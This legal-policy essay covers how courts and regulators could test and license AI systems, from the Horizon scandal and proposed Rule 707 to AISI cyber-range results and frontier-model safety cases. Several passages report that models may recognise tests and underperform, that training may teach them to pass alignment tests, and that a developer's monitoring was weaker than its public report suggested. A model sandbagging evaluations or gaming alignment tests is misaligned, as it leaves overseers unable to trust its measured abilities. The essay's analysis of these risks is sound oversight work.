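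The presumption that computer systems are reliable is convenient for a till receipt or a phone bill, but it fails when only the side that benefits from it holds the evidence against it. Marshall (2020), in *English law's evidential presumption that computer systems are reliable*, blames it for the Horizon convictions, about 900 of which he expected to need review. The defendants could not show that the system was faulty because the Post Office did not disclose the error records until 2019. In *Ewert*, by contrast, the Supreme Court of Canada did not require the prisoner to produce research that only the prison service could have carried out.

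The UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (January 2025) asked for views on the presumption. Probable Futures, an academic research project, replied that prosecutors and software developers should have to prove that a system is reliable. A full return to the old rule would bring back the pointless certificates. The old rule might not have exposed Horizon's faults either, since a Fujitsu employee could have signed a statement that the system was working. Requiring the prosecution to hand over the error log and update history would have helped the defendants more. The call for evidence has closed, and the government that issued it left office in 2026 without publishing an outcome.

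### Proposed Rule 707

An American committee has drafted a rule, proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707, that would require a party offering an AI system's output without an expert to prove that the output is reliable. The existing Rule 702, which governs the screening of experts in federal trials, does not clearly apply in such cases, for example when a party offers the output through a police employee who ran a facial recognition search without knowing how the software works.

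The committee published a first draft in August 2025. It heard testimony at two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Meeting Agenda* (2026). Some commenters thought there was no problem to solve yet, while the ACLU and the New York City Bar Association said it was already occurring, especially in criminal cases. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, sets out the version the committee revised in May. It would normally require an expert to explain how the system produced its result, but in exceptional cases a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. A draft note lists what judges would usually consider:

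- whether the training data represent the population in the case
- whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances
- what records the system keeps, and whether someone else can reproduce or audit the result
- whether people independent of the developer have evaluated it and can get access to it
- whether the opposing side has received enough information about how it works

These questions are better than the ones most judges had in the earlier cases. Asking them would have exposed the lack of a Wisconsin study in *Loomis* and the secrecy of the Houston teacher scores. The note also gives sensible advice on systems that nobody can explain. A judge should usually exclude their output, but the party offering it can overcome the objection with validation studies that show a low error rate.

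However, the rule concerns whether a jury or judge may hear a particular result at trial. It would not have changed the outcome in *Loomis*, because it would not apply at sentencing, and it would not help a judge who reviews an agency's decision on the administrative record. A system that failed the rule's test in one courtroom could also remain in use everywhere else.

The committee decided in May 2026 not to publish the revised draft for comment until it had consulted technology experts in the fall. It scheduled a symposium for October, according to *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, a paper by LCJ, which campaigns on civil court rules. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials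 as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules.

### Experts who work for the judge

Rule 706 lets a federal judge appoint an expert instead of choosing between two paid by the parties. The expert gives any findings to both sides, and either side may question the expert under oath before trial and in court. In most civil cases, the parties split the expert's fee as the judge directs. In 1996, Judge Sam Pointer appointed four scientists to examine whether silicone breast implants caused disease. They reported in 1998 that the evidence did not establish a link. Their report influenced thousands of claims, but it took about two years, and an AI developer could replace the model under examination in that time.

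Judges seldom appoint their own experts. In *Court-Appointed Experts* (1993), a survey for the research arm of the federal courts, Joe Cecil and Thomas Willging found that only about a fifth of the judges who replied had ever appointed one, and roughly half of those had done so only once. Many judges thought that few cases needed a court-appointed expert, and others did not want to interfere with the parties' control over the evidence. Judges also often realize only when the trial is close that the parties' experts are not addressing each other's points, which leaves little time to find a third expert.

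Rule 53 lets judges appoint special masters to take evidence, manage technical disputes between the parties and monitor compliance with an order. If a party objects to a master's factual findings, the judge normally has to decide the point afresh. Masters are also rare. Willging and colleagues reported in 2000 that federal judges had considered appointing a master in about 3 of every 1,000 civil cases. Under the rule, judges should generally do the work themselves and use a master only where the parties agree or the circumstances justify it.

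A master is better suited to continuing review than to a trial, because the master can keep asking questions after the judgment. Judge Winmill appointed one in Idaho, for example, although years after the settlement. A master appointed at the start could have told him that the state was testing its new tool too late. But neither rule gives an expert access to a system owned by someone outside the case, and an expert's opinion of software she has not seen is of limited use.

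### Engineers on the bench

Congress went further for nuclear power. Since 1962 the Atomic Energy Act has let the agency that licenses reactors hold hearings before a three-member board. One member must be qualified to conduct legal proceedings, and the other two have technical or other suitable qualifications. These Atomic Safety and Licensing Boards can take sworn evidence, question witnesses themselves and decide whether an applicant has proved its case. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which appoints them, can review their decisions.

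In *Private Fuel Storage* (2003), a board tested a numerical condition. A group of utilities wanted to store spent nuclear fuel in 4,000 casks in Skull Valley, Utah, under a route that F-16 fighters used to reach a bombing range. The facility had to be designed to withstand a crash unless the chance of one was below about 1 in a million per year. The standard estimate was

P = C × N × A / w

Here C is the number of crashes per mile flown, N is the number of flights a year, A is the area of the target and w is the width of the flight path. The company multiplied the result by a fifth factor, on the theory that a pilot about to eject would usually steer away from the casks.

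| | Company | Board |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per mile flown | 2.736 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.736 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Flights a year | 5,870 | 7,040 |
| Target area, in square miles | 0.1337 | 0.1337 |
| Width of flight path | 10 miles | 6 miles |
| Crashes in which the pilot would steer away | 85.5% | None counted |
| Chance of a hit per year | 0.3 in a million | 4.3 in a million |

The board found that the company had not proved its claim about pilots, and that finding decided the issue. If the board had accepted the claim and kept its other figures, the chance would have been about 0.6 in a million, and the facility would have passed. Generalist judges could have followed the argument about what a pilot does in the seconds before ejecting, but the technical members could also see how much the result depended on it.

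The company then argued that a cask would survive most crashes. Further hearings followed, largely closed to the public for security reasons. In 2005 a board accepted, by two votes to one, that the chance of a crash releasing radiation was below 1 in a million. The Commission issued the license in 2006, but the Interior Department blocked the project, and nobody built it.

Like most of the courts discussed so far, the board checked the condition only once. Anyone who later believed that the number of flights had doubled would have had to petition the agency's staff to act, and courts have generally declined to review the staff's refusals. Hill Air Force Base, where the F-16s were stationed, has since switched to F-35s. If the storage site had been operating, the crash rate would have had to be recalculated, and no rule guaranteed that a board would examine the new figure.

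### Patent judges with technical degrees

Europe's Unified Patent Court, which opened in June 2023, also has technical specialists as judges. Unlike court experts, they vote on the decision. A central division panel normally has two legally qualified judges and one technically qualified judge, and patent appeals go to three legally qualified and two technically qualified judges. In the local divisions, which hear most patent infringement claims, the panel has three legally qualified judges and can ask for a technically qualified judge to join.

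A technical judge needs a degree and proven expertise in a field of technology, and must know the relevant civil law. The court draws these judges from a pool, so a chemist can hear a drug case and an electrical engineer a dispute over phones. A small permanent tribunal would struggle to match judges to AI cases in this way. An expert in nuclear engineering is no better placed than a lawyer to judge a cyberattack classifier, and an expert in language models may know little about cameras.

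The pool of technical judges also creates conflicts of interest. Many work part-time, and some are patent attorneys whose firms advise companies in the same industry. The court's rules bar them from cases in which they have a conflict, but an attorney can have a professional interest in how the law develops even without a client in the case. Conflicts would be harder to avoid with AI, because many of the people who understand frontier models work for a few developers, used to work for them or hope to.

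### What expertise does not fix

The usual objection to specialist bodies is capture, meaning that they come to share the outlook of the industry they judge. A nuclear licensing board is open to this suspicion because the agency that wants to complete the licensing process also appoints its members. In January 1984 a board refused an operating license for the nearly finished Byron plant in Illinois because it lacked confidence in the checks on contractors' work. An appeal body ordered more hearings, which covered the results of a large reinspection, and the board approved the license that October. A captured board would be unlikely to have refused the license at first, but the episode also shows how strong the pressure is to find a way to approve a plant that has already cost billions.

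A narrow outlook is harder to detect. The Skull Valley board could decide whether a crash was more likely than 1 in a million, but it had no particular authority to say whether people in Utah should accept that risk. A bench of engineers may treat an inherited threshold as an engineering fact. Specialists also tend to share their field's assumptions, so a lawyer who asks a naive question about why pilots would steer away can be useful. This is an argument for mixed panels over purely technical ones.

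*Bates*, like the Massachusetts breath-test cases, suggests that access to records matters more than a court's technical competence. A judge without a technical panel made detailed findings about an extremely complicated system once he had Fujitsu's records and two experts to explain them. Even a panel of three software engineers could have reached the wrong answer if they had been told that the error log was mostly about printers. Competence still helps, as the surveillance court's trouble with the NSA's alert list showed.

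### A judge's permission before the cameras go on

The EU's AI Act involves a judge at the start of a deployment. Article 5 bans the police from using real-time remote biometric identification, such as live facial recognition, in public places, with three exceptions. They may use it to search for missing people and particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack, or to find a suspect in a listed serious crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years.

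Each use needs advance permission from a court or from an independent authority whose decisions are binding. The police must submit a reasoned request, which the judge may grant only if objective evidence or clear indications show that the use is necessary and proportionate for one of the permitted aims. The use must also be limited to what is strictly necessary in duration, area and people targeted.

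In a justified emergency, the police can start scanning without permission but must request it without undue delay, and within 24 hours at the latest. If the judge refuses, they must stop immediately and delete all the data and results. Deletion limits how the police can use the results of an unlawful search, but an operation at a football match may scan the whole crowd and end before the judge has read the request.

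The test is much more about necessity than performance. Article 5 does not require the judge to find that the system's false positive rate is below a set level, although a careful judge could find a search disproportionate partly because the rate is high. Other parts of the Act deal with accuracy and testing. This division makes sense for urgent requests, because validating a camera system takes longer than an afternoon. But it works only if someone else has tested the version in use and the judge sees the results.

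The exceptions also take effect only once a country passes its own law to allow such use, and countries may adopt stricter rules or none. National authorities must send the European Commission yearly reports on use, and the Commission publishes a summary without sensitive operational details, so the public may learn of a deployment long after it ended. In March 2025 Hungary passed a law that banned Pride marches and let police use facial recognition to identify people who attended. Attending a banned march is not one of the serious crimes on the Act's list, so no judge could have authorized live identification of the marchers on that ground. Matching their faces later from recorded images would have fallen under looser rules.

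## What reviewing conditions on advanced AI would require

Under the EU's rule, a judge approves one police operation at a time. Permission to release a frontier model would be harder to review, because it would depend on what the model could do for any user. Suppose a law let a developer offer a model to the public only while the model could not break into a hardened company network unaided. No US statute sets such a condition, but British test results show whether it would have held in 2026.

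### True in July, false in November

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practicing attacks. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that imitates a small, weakly defended company network. In AISI's tests, it finished all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI then built harder ranges. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, covers the hardest one, which has stronger security and no planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the figures for three OpenAI models.

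| Model | Result on Zero Energy | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The US government approved the broad release of GPT-5.6 on July 8, and AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13. On this range, the condition held for GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released in July, but failed for a successor about four months later. Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, so a regulator that began building its test on the day it granted permission might not have finished before the next model arrived.

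GPT-5.6 Sol had not changed, so a permission for that exact version could have continued, but one for "OpenAI's current model" would have extended to a system that broke into the network every time.

### Turning the sentence into a test

Lawyers could argue about almost every word of the condition. AISI had to give each word a practical meaning, and *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists the limits of the meanings AISI chose.

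| Wording | In AISI's test | What someone could dispute |
|---|---|---|
| "Unaided" | The model received a goal, a computer with network access and no domain credentials | A misconfigured router let it pose as a machine inside the network |
| "Hardened" | Endpoint protection, signed or encrypted internal traffic, a separate workstation for administrators | No security staff, some Windows protections switched off, no patches from September 2026 or later |
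| "Break into" | Recover the password hash of the research domain's main administrator account | A real attacker may also need to steal files or stay hidden |
| "Company network" | A small network on the company's own premises | Most organizations also rely on cloud services |

OpenAI could have told a court that the condition still held because nobody was defending the network. A challenger could have replied that many real companies have nobody monitoring their networks overnight. A judge trained as an engineer could explain both arguments but could not say which kind of network the legislature meant.

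The choice of target matters just as much. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges and none of the "Elite" ones. The model could therefore fail a condition based on Zero Energy but meet one based on Irregular's top level. OpenAI's own definition also leaves the choice of target open. It rates a model's cyber abilities "Critical" if, among other things, the model can carry out new kinds of attack on "hardened targets" when given a general goal.

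The result can also depend on the spending limit. If each run had stopped at $300, at least half of GPT-6 Astra's successful runs would have ended before succeeding, while at least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's would still have succeeded. The limit should reflect what a serious attacker could afford, and somebody would have to revise it as prices fell.

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so it measured their ability rather than what a member of the public could get them to do. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra even though it rated the model Critical, and had earlier described strengthening its safeguards for a model at that level. A legislature could similarly allow a capable model onto the market if its safeguards passed a separate test. It would then be relying on a condition about safeguards, which is harder to prove than one about ability because attackers choose what to try.

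### How many failures prove inability?

One verified success disproves a claim that a model "cannot" do a task, but proving the claim takes far more work. If a model fails ten times in a row, its success rate could still be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level. By the rule of three, about 60 straight failures would show that the rate was below 5%, and about 300 that it was below 1%. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, 300 runs would use about $50,000 of computing, which a frontier developer can easily afford. But at 15.4 hours each, they would take more than six months one after another, so the tester would need many copies of the range to run them in parallel.

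Repeating the same range also gives little evidence about other networks. A better condition might require that the model never gain administrator control in 60 runs spread over several ranges the developer has not seen, with safeguards off and up to $1,000 of model use per run. It would also have to specify how to count runs that crash, since AISI's result for GPT-6 Astra covers only completed runs.

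A judge could check compliance with that wording without deciding what "hardened" means. Choosing the numbers would still require a value judgment. A model with a 5% chance of breaking into each of 20 networks would get into at least one about 64% of the time, so a legislature would have to decide whether 5% was low enough.

### Access, records and retests

The tester needs a version of the model without safeguards, which ordinary customers cannot get. A statute would have to require the developer to supply it and treat a refusal as a failed test. Even with that version, the model might perform below its real ability. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that its models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. Testers can reduce this risk by training a copy of the model to do its best on similar tasks, but that requires deeper access than running the model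 does.

A reviewer also needs a record of every run, including the exact model version, the tools, the instructions and each command. Without it, a court could not tell whether a success depended on the misconfigured router. Logs from public use can show whether customers are getting the model to do things that testers thought the safeguards would stop.

A new model should always trigger a retest. So should new tools that let an existing model work for longer, because Zorz reports that better supporting software or a bigger budget could improve the results. Some retests have to be scheduled by date, since an outsider may discover a better way to use a model that its developer hasn't changed. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) that periodic assessments of a whole company looked much more promising for some risks than assessing a single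 model at release. An expiry date, like those on the surveillance court's certifications, would stop a developer from gaining by delaying a retest.

### Who must prove it, and how fast?

The developer should carry the burden of proof, because it holds the model and can pay for more runs. OpenAI applied a similar rule to itself before releasing Astra, when it said it could not rule out the Critical level and stepped up its testing of safeguards.

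The power to suspend should come in stages. A regulator could first restrict a model to vetted customers or disable the tools it needs for attacks, and order a full withdrawal only if that failed. The recall of Fable 5 in June, by contrast, cut off every user over a dispute about one kind of misuse. Once a developer has published a model's weights, other people hold copies and none of these powers helps, so the test for such a model has to come before release.

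Testing can be quick once a range exists. AISI needed four days to test GPT-6.2 Astra, but its results became public about two weeks after OpenAI launched the model. A statute could require testers to give the regulator their results within days. It could also make any emergency restriction lapse unless the regulator defended it before a judge within, say, two weeks.

Some of the evidence would have to stay sealed, because the models devised new techniques during the test and a full record of a successful attack could show others how to carry out another. The judge and both sides' cleared experts could read the record under a protective order, and the public could see the wording of the condition, the number of runs and the result.

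Someone also has to be entitled to bring the case. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), the U.S. Supreme Court held that people who sue in federal court over a future injury must show that it is "certainly impending". A hospital that feared an AI-assisted attack at some unknown date would struggle to show this. The simplest solution is a statute that lets a public official, such as an attorney general, sue before anyone is harmed. But an official may be reluctant to act against a major employer or a favored company, so the statute could also let outsiders demand a retest and challenge a refusal.

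### Checking the audit instead of the answer

In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), Nicholas Caputo, a law professor at Johns Hopkins, proposes that judges rely on independent audits instead of settling technical questions themselves, an approach he calls "deference to audit". A government agency that uses AI in its own decisions would have to keep a dossier on each system, covering its data, test results, known weaknesses, monitoring plan and changes. If independent auditors confirmed that the agency met set audit standards, a court would presume that the technical side of its decision was reasonable. A challenger could still win by identifying a specific flaw, such as a bias that the tests had missed. Caputo does not write about licensing, but the idea could extend to it.

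He also proposes a legal requirement for an agency to give notice and revise the dossier if a change significantly affects the system's results, the reasons for them or the people they concern. The agency would only have to log small adjustments.

Caputo's approach suits courts because judges are good at checking whether someone followed a procedure. A court could easily establish that AISI recorded its runs and disclosed the router fault. But even a perfect audit would leave open whether a network without security staff was "hardened", which is the main dispute in the worked example. Caputo partly anticipates this problem by requiring agencies to state the value choices built into a system. His approach also depends on auditors seeing all the evidence. The Massachusetts judge who first reviewed the breath tests trusted a laboratory that had hidden hundreds of failed calibrations.

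Caputo accepts that his proposal fails if the cost of auditing rises as fast as the complexity of the systems. Zero Energy is a discouraging example because AISI spent five months on the range and two models solved it the first time it was used. But AISI can test other developers' models on the same range, which spreads that work over more evaluations.

### Certificates that can expire

Other proposals concentrate on the permission itself. Saparning (2026), in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, would give each deployment five scores from 0 to 100, for risk, alignment with human goals, effects on third parties, human control and auditability. The rule is

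approve if min(R, A, E, C, T) ≥ τ

where τ stands for the thresholds that a country sets for a particular use. Every score must reach its threshold, so good record-keeping cannot make up for a faulty shutdown mechanism. For the most dangerous uses, the bottom of each score's margin of error must reach it too. The developer then receives a digitally signed certificate with an expiry date, which the authority can suspend or revoke after an incident, a change in the law or signs of drift. A hospital or an insurer could check its status automatically.

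This would solve a real problem, because customers would know at once that a permission had ended. The scores are less convincing. Saparning defines risk as the probability and severity of harm, but his rule approves systems with high scores, so a regulator would have to reverse the scale before using it. It would also have to decide how to score 12 break-ins in 12 runs. The digital signatures show whether anyone has altered the evidence, but not whether it is complete. The Massachusetts laboratory could have signed every worksheet it handed over and still hidden the rest.

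*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposal by an independent researcher, deals more carefully with change. It ties each piece of evidence to one configuration, meaning the model together with its tools, permissions and safeguards, and gives it an expiry date and a list of the components it depends on. If a developer replaces a filter, the evidence about that filter lapses, but evidence about an unrelated spending limit may survive. Under the proposal, an unresolved question never counts as proof of safety.

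That would avoid repeating every test after a small update. But someone has to list the dependencies correctly, and developers often cannot predict which abilities a new round of training will affect. With a new model, nearly all the evidence about abilities would lapse at once. Srivastava says nobody has yet validated any of the framework in practice.

### Safety cases and the evidence they leave out

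A safety case is a developer's structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans et al., 2024) sketches one for almost exactly the worked condition. The developer describes how a model could help with a cyberattack, chooses tasks that stand in for those dangers, and argues that a model that fails the tasks could not cause the harm. A court could then ask which step no longer held. After December's results, the developer of GPT-6.2 Astra could no longer argue that the model was safe because it failed Zero Energy, though it might argue that its safeguards were strong enough.

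The template's weakness is that a model's performance on the tasks may not reflect what it can do in the real world. A model may fail because the testers gave it poor tools, or because their tasks omitted the easiest route for an attacker. A developer also has an interest in choosing tasks its model will fail.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* has a similar structure. Its section on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, makes eight main claims. These include that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that serious unknown misalignment is very unlikely. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) doubts that anyone can yet audit claims like these properly, because companies rarely make structured claims that outsiders can cleanly confirm or refute, and because training may teach models to do well on tests of alignment.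 She is right about misalignment, but her objection has less force against the hacking condition, since a model that recovers an administrator's password has shown that it can do so, whatever its motives.

METR's review of part of Anthropic's risk report shows how much a reviewer's conclusions can depend on what it gets to read. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal version of the report. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from its models low as of July. But it reached that view mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker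 than the public evidence suggested.

The withheld examples did not reverse METR's conclusion, because that conclusion did not depend on the monitoring. But they could have decided a court case about a safeguard condition. A judge with only the public report would have thought the monitoring was stronger than METR did, and would have had no reason to ask for more information. METR's reason for agreeing is also likely to stop holding as models become more capable, which can happen within months. The safety case would then have to rely on the monitoring.

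Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but made no redactions. METR had much more access for its next one, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on the findings, compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it said it was plausible that the overall factor did exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

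If a permission ended at a factor of two, a court that read only the public sentence might conclude that the condition still held, when the private sentence suggests that nobody could be sure. To prevent this, a statute could require the developer to give the regulator every estimate it had made of a figure named in a condition, with the margin of error for each.

### Protecting developers, and the case against licensing

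A regulator can also misuse a licensing system by delaying a decision on an application or repeatedly demanding more tests. Vagle wants any such system to include free-speech protections, and the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, offers a model. The Court required the censor to approve a film or go to court within a short, fixed period, and to prove there that the film was not protected speech. It also required a prompt judicial decision.

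A fixed deadline and a quick hearing would suit AI well. Placing the burden of proof on the government would be harder, because a regulator needs the developer's help to learn what a model can do, whereas a censor can simply watch a film in two hours. If the government had to prove the danger within days, an uncooperative developer would win by stalling. The deadline could instead run only from when the developer had handed over the model and its records.

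Some critics reject licensing altogether. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) argue that restricting powerful models works only if nearly every developer in the world complies, which becomes less likely as the cost of building them falls. They also argue that licensing would concentrate the industry in a few companies. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead put the effort into defending the targets of attacks. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gave similar advice after the Zero Energy results, urging organizations to reassess their risks.

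Their argument is strongest against a permanent ban, which would restrain one company while its rivals caught up, and weaker against a short delay. Even a few months without general access to the most capable model could help organizations repair their networks, if defenders got access first. A licensing rule can create that delay if it binds only the few developers at the frontier.

### What state laws supply

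Three American states have passed laws on frontier developers, and none makes a release depend on a test like the one above. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), California's SB 53 has since January 2026 required developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report incidents within 15 days. From January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

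These laws provide records, deadlines and, in Illinois, an outside auditor, but they lack a condition written by the state. California comes closest, because SB 53 lets the attorney general seek penalties from a large developer that fails to follow its own framework. If a company had promised not to release a model that could break into hardened networks, a court might have to decide whether it had released one. But the company chooses the promise and can change it. Anthropic's August report lists revised thresholds for AI research and for biological and chemical weapons. Such revisions may be justified, but a condition binds a developer less tightly if the developer can rewrite it.

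Yearly audits would also be too slow to catch what happened with Zero Energy. If an auditor had visited in July 2026 and returned a year later, both Astra models would have arrived between the visits. An audit could still establish whether the company had tested each new model before release and told the public what it found.

### A lawsuit without a licensing law

On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

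Those warnings help the plaintiffs, since a company can hardly call a danger imaginary after its chief executive has described it. But they do not show what any particular model can do, and the AISI results would be better evidence of that. The companies can also answer that warning about a technology is not an admission that they build it unfairly.

Plaintiffs may also lack the right to sue. Under California's unfair competition law, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the practice it challenges. The state's supreme court relaxed this requirement for organizations in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), when it held that staff time spent responding to a practice could count as such a loss. Public Citizen might qualify if it had diverted staff from other work to deal with the companies' conduct.

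The order that the plaintiffs want poses a harder problem, because there is no statutory condition to apply. A judge in San Francisco would have to decide which models are too advanced, what evidence would show that development could safely resume, and who would examine that evidence. Those conditions would apply to five companies at once and to models that do not exist yet. The appeal court in Buenos Aires had a city law on oversight to enforce, but the city's cameras had still not undergone an agreed audit more than three years later.

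A narrower claim would be easier to judge. California courts have let plaintiffs use the unfair competition law to enforce other statutes that give them no right to sue. A nonprofit could argue that a developer had broken SB 53 by releasing a model contrary to its published framework, although the developer would reply that the legislature left enforcement to the attorney general. If the claim survived, the judge would at least have a written promise, a particular model and test results to compare.
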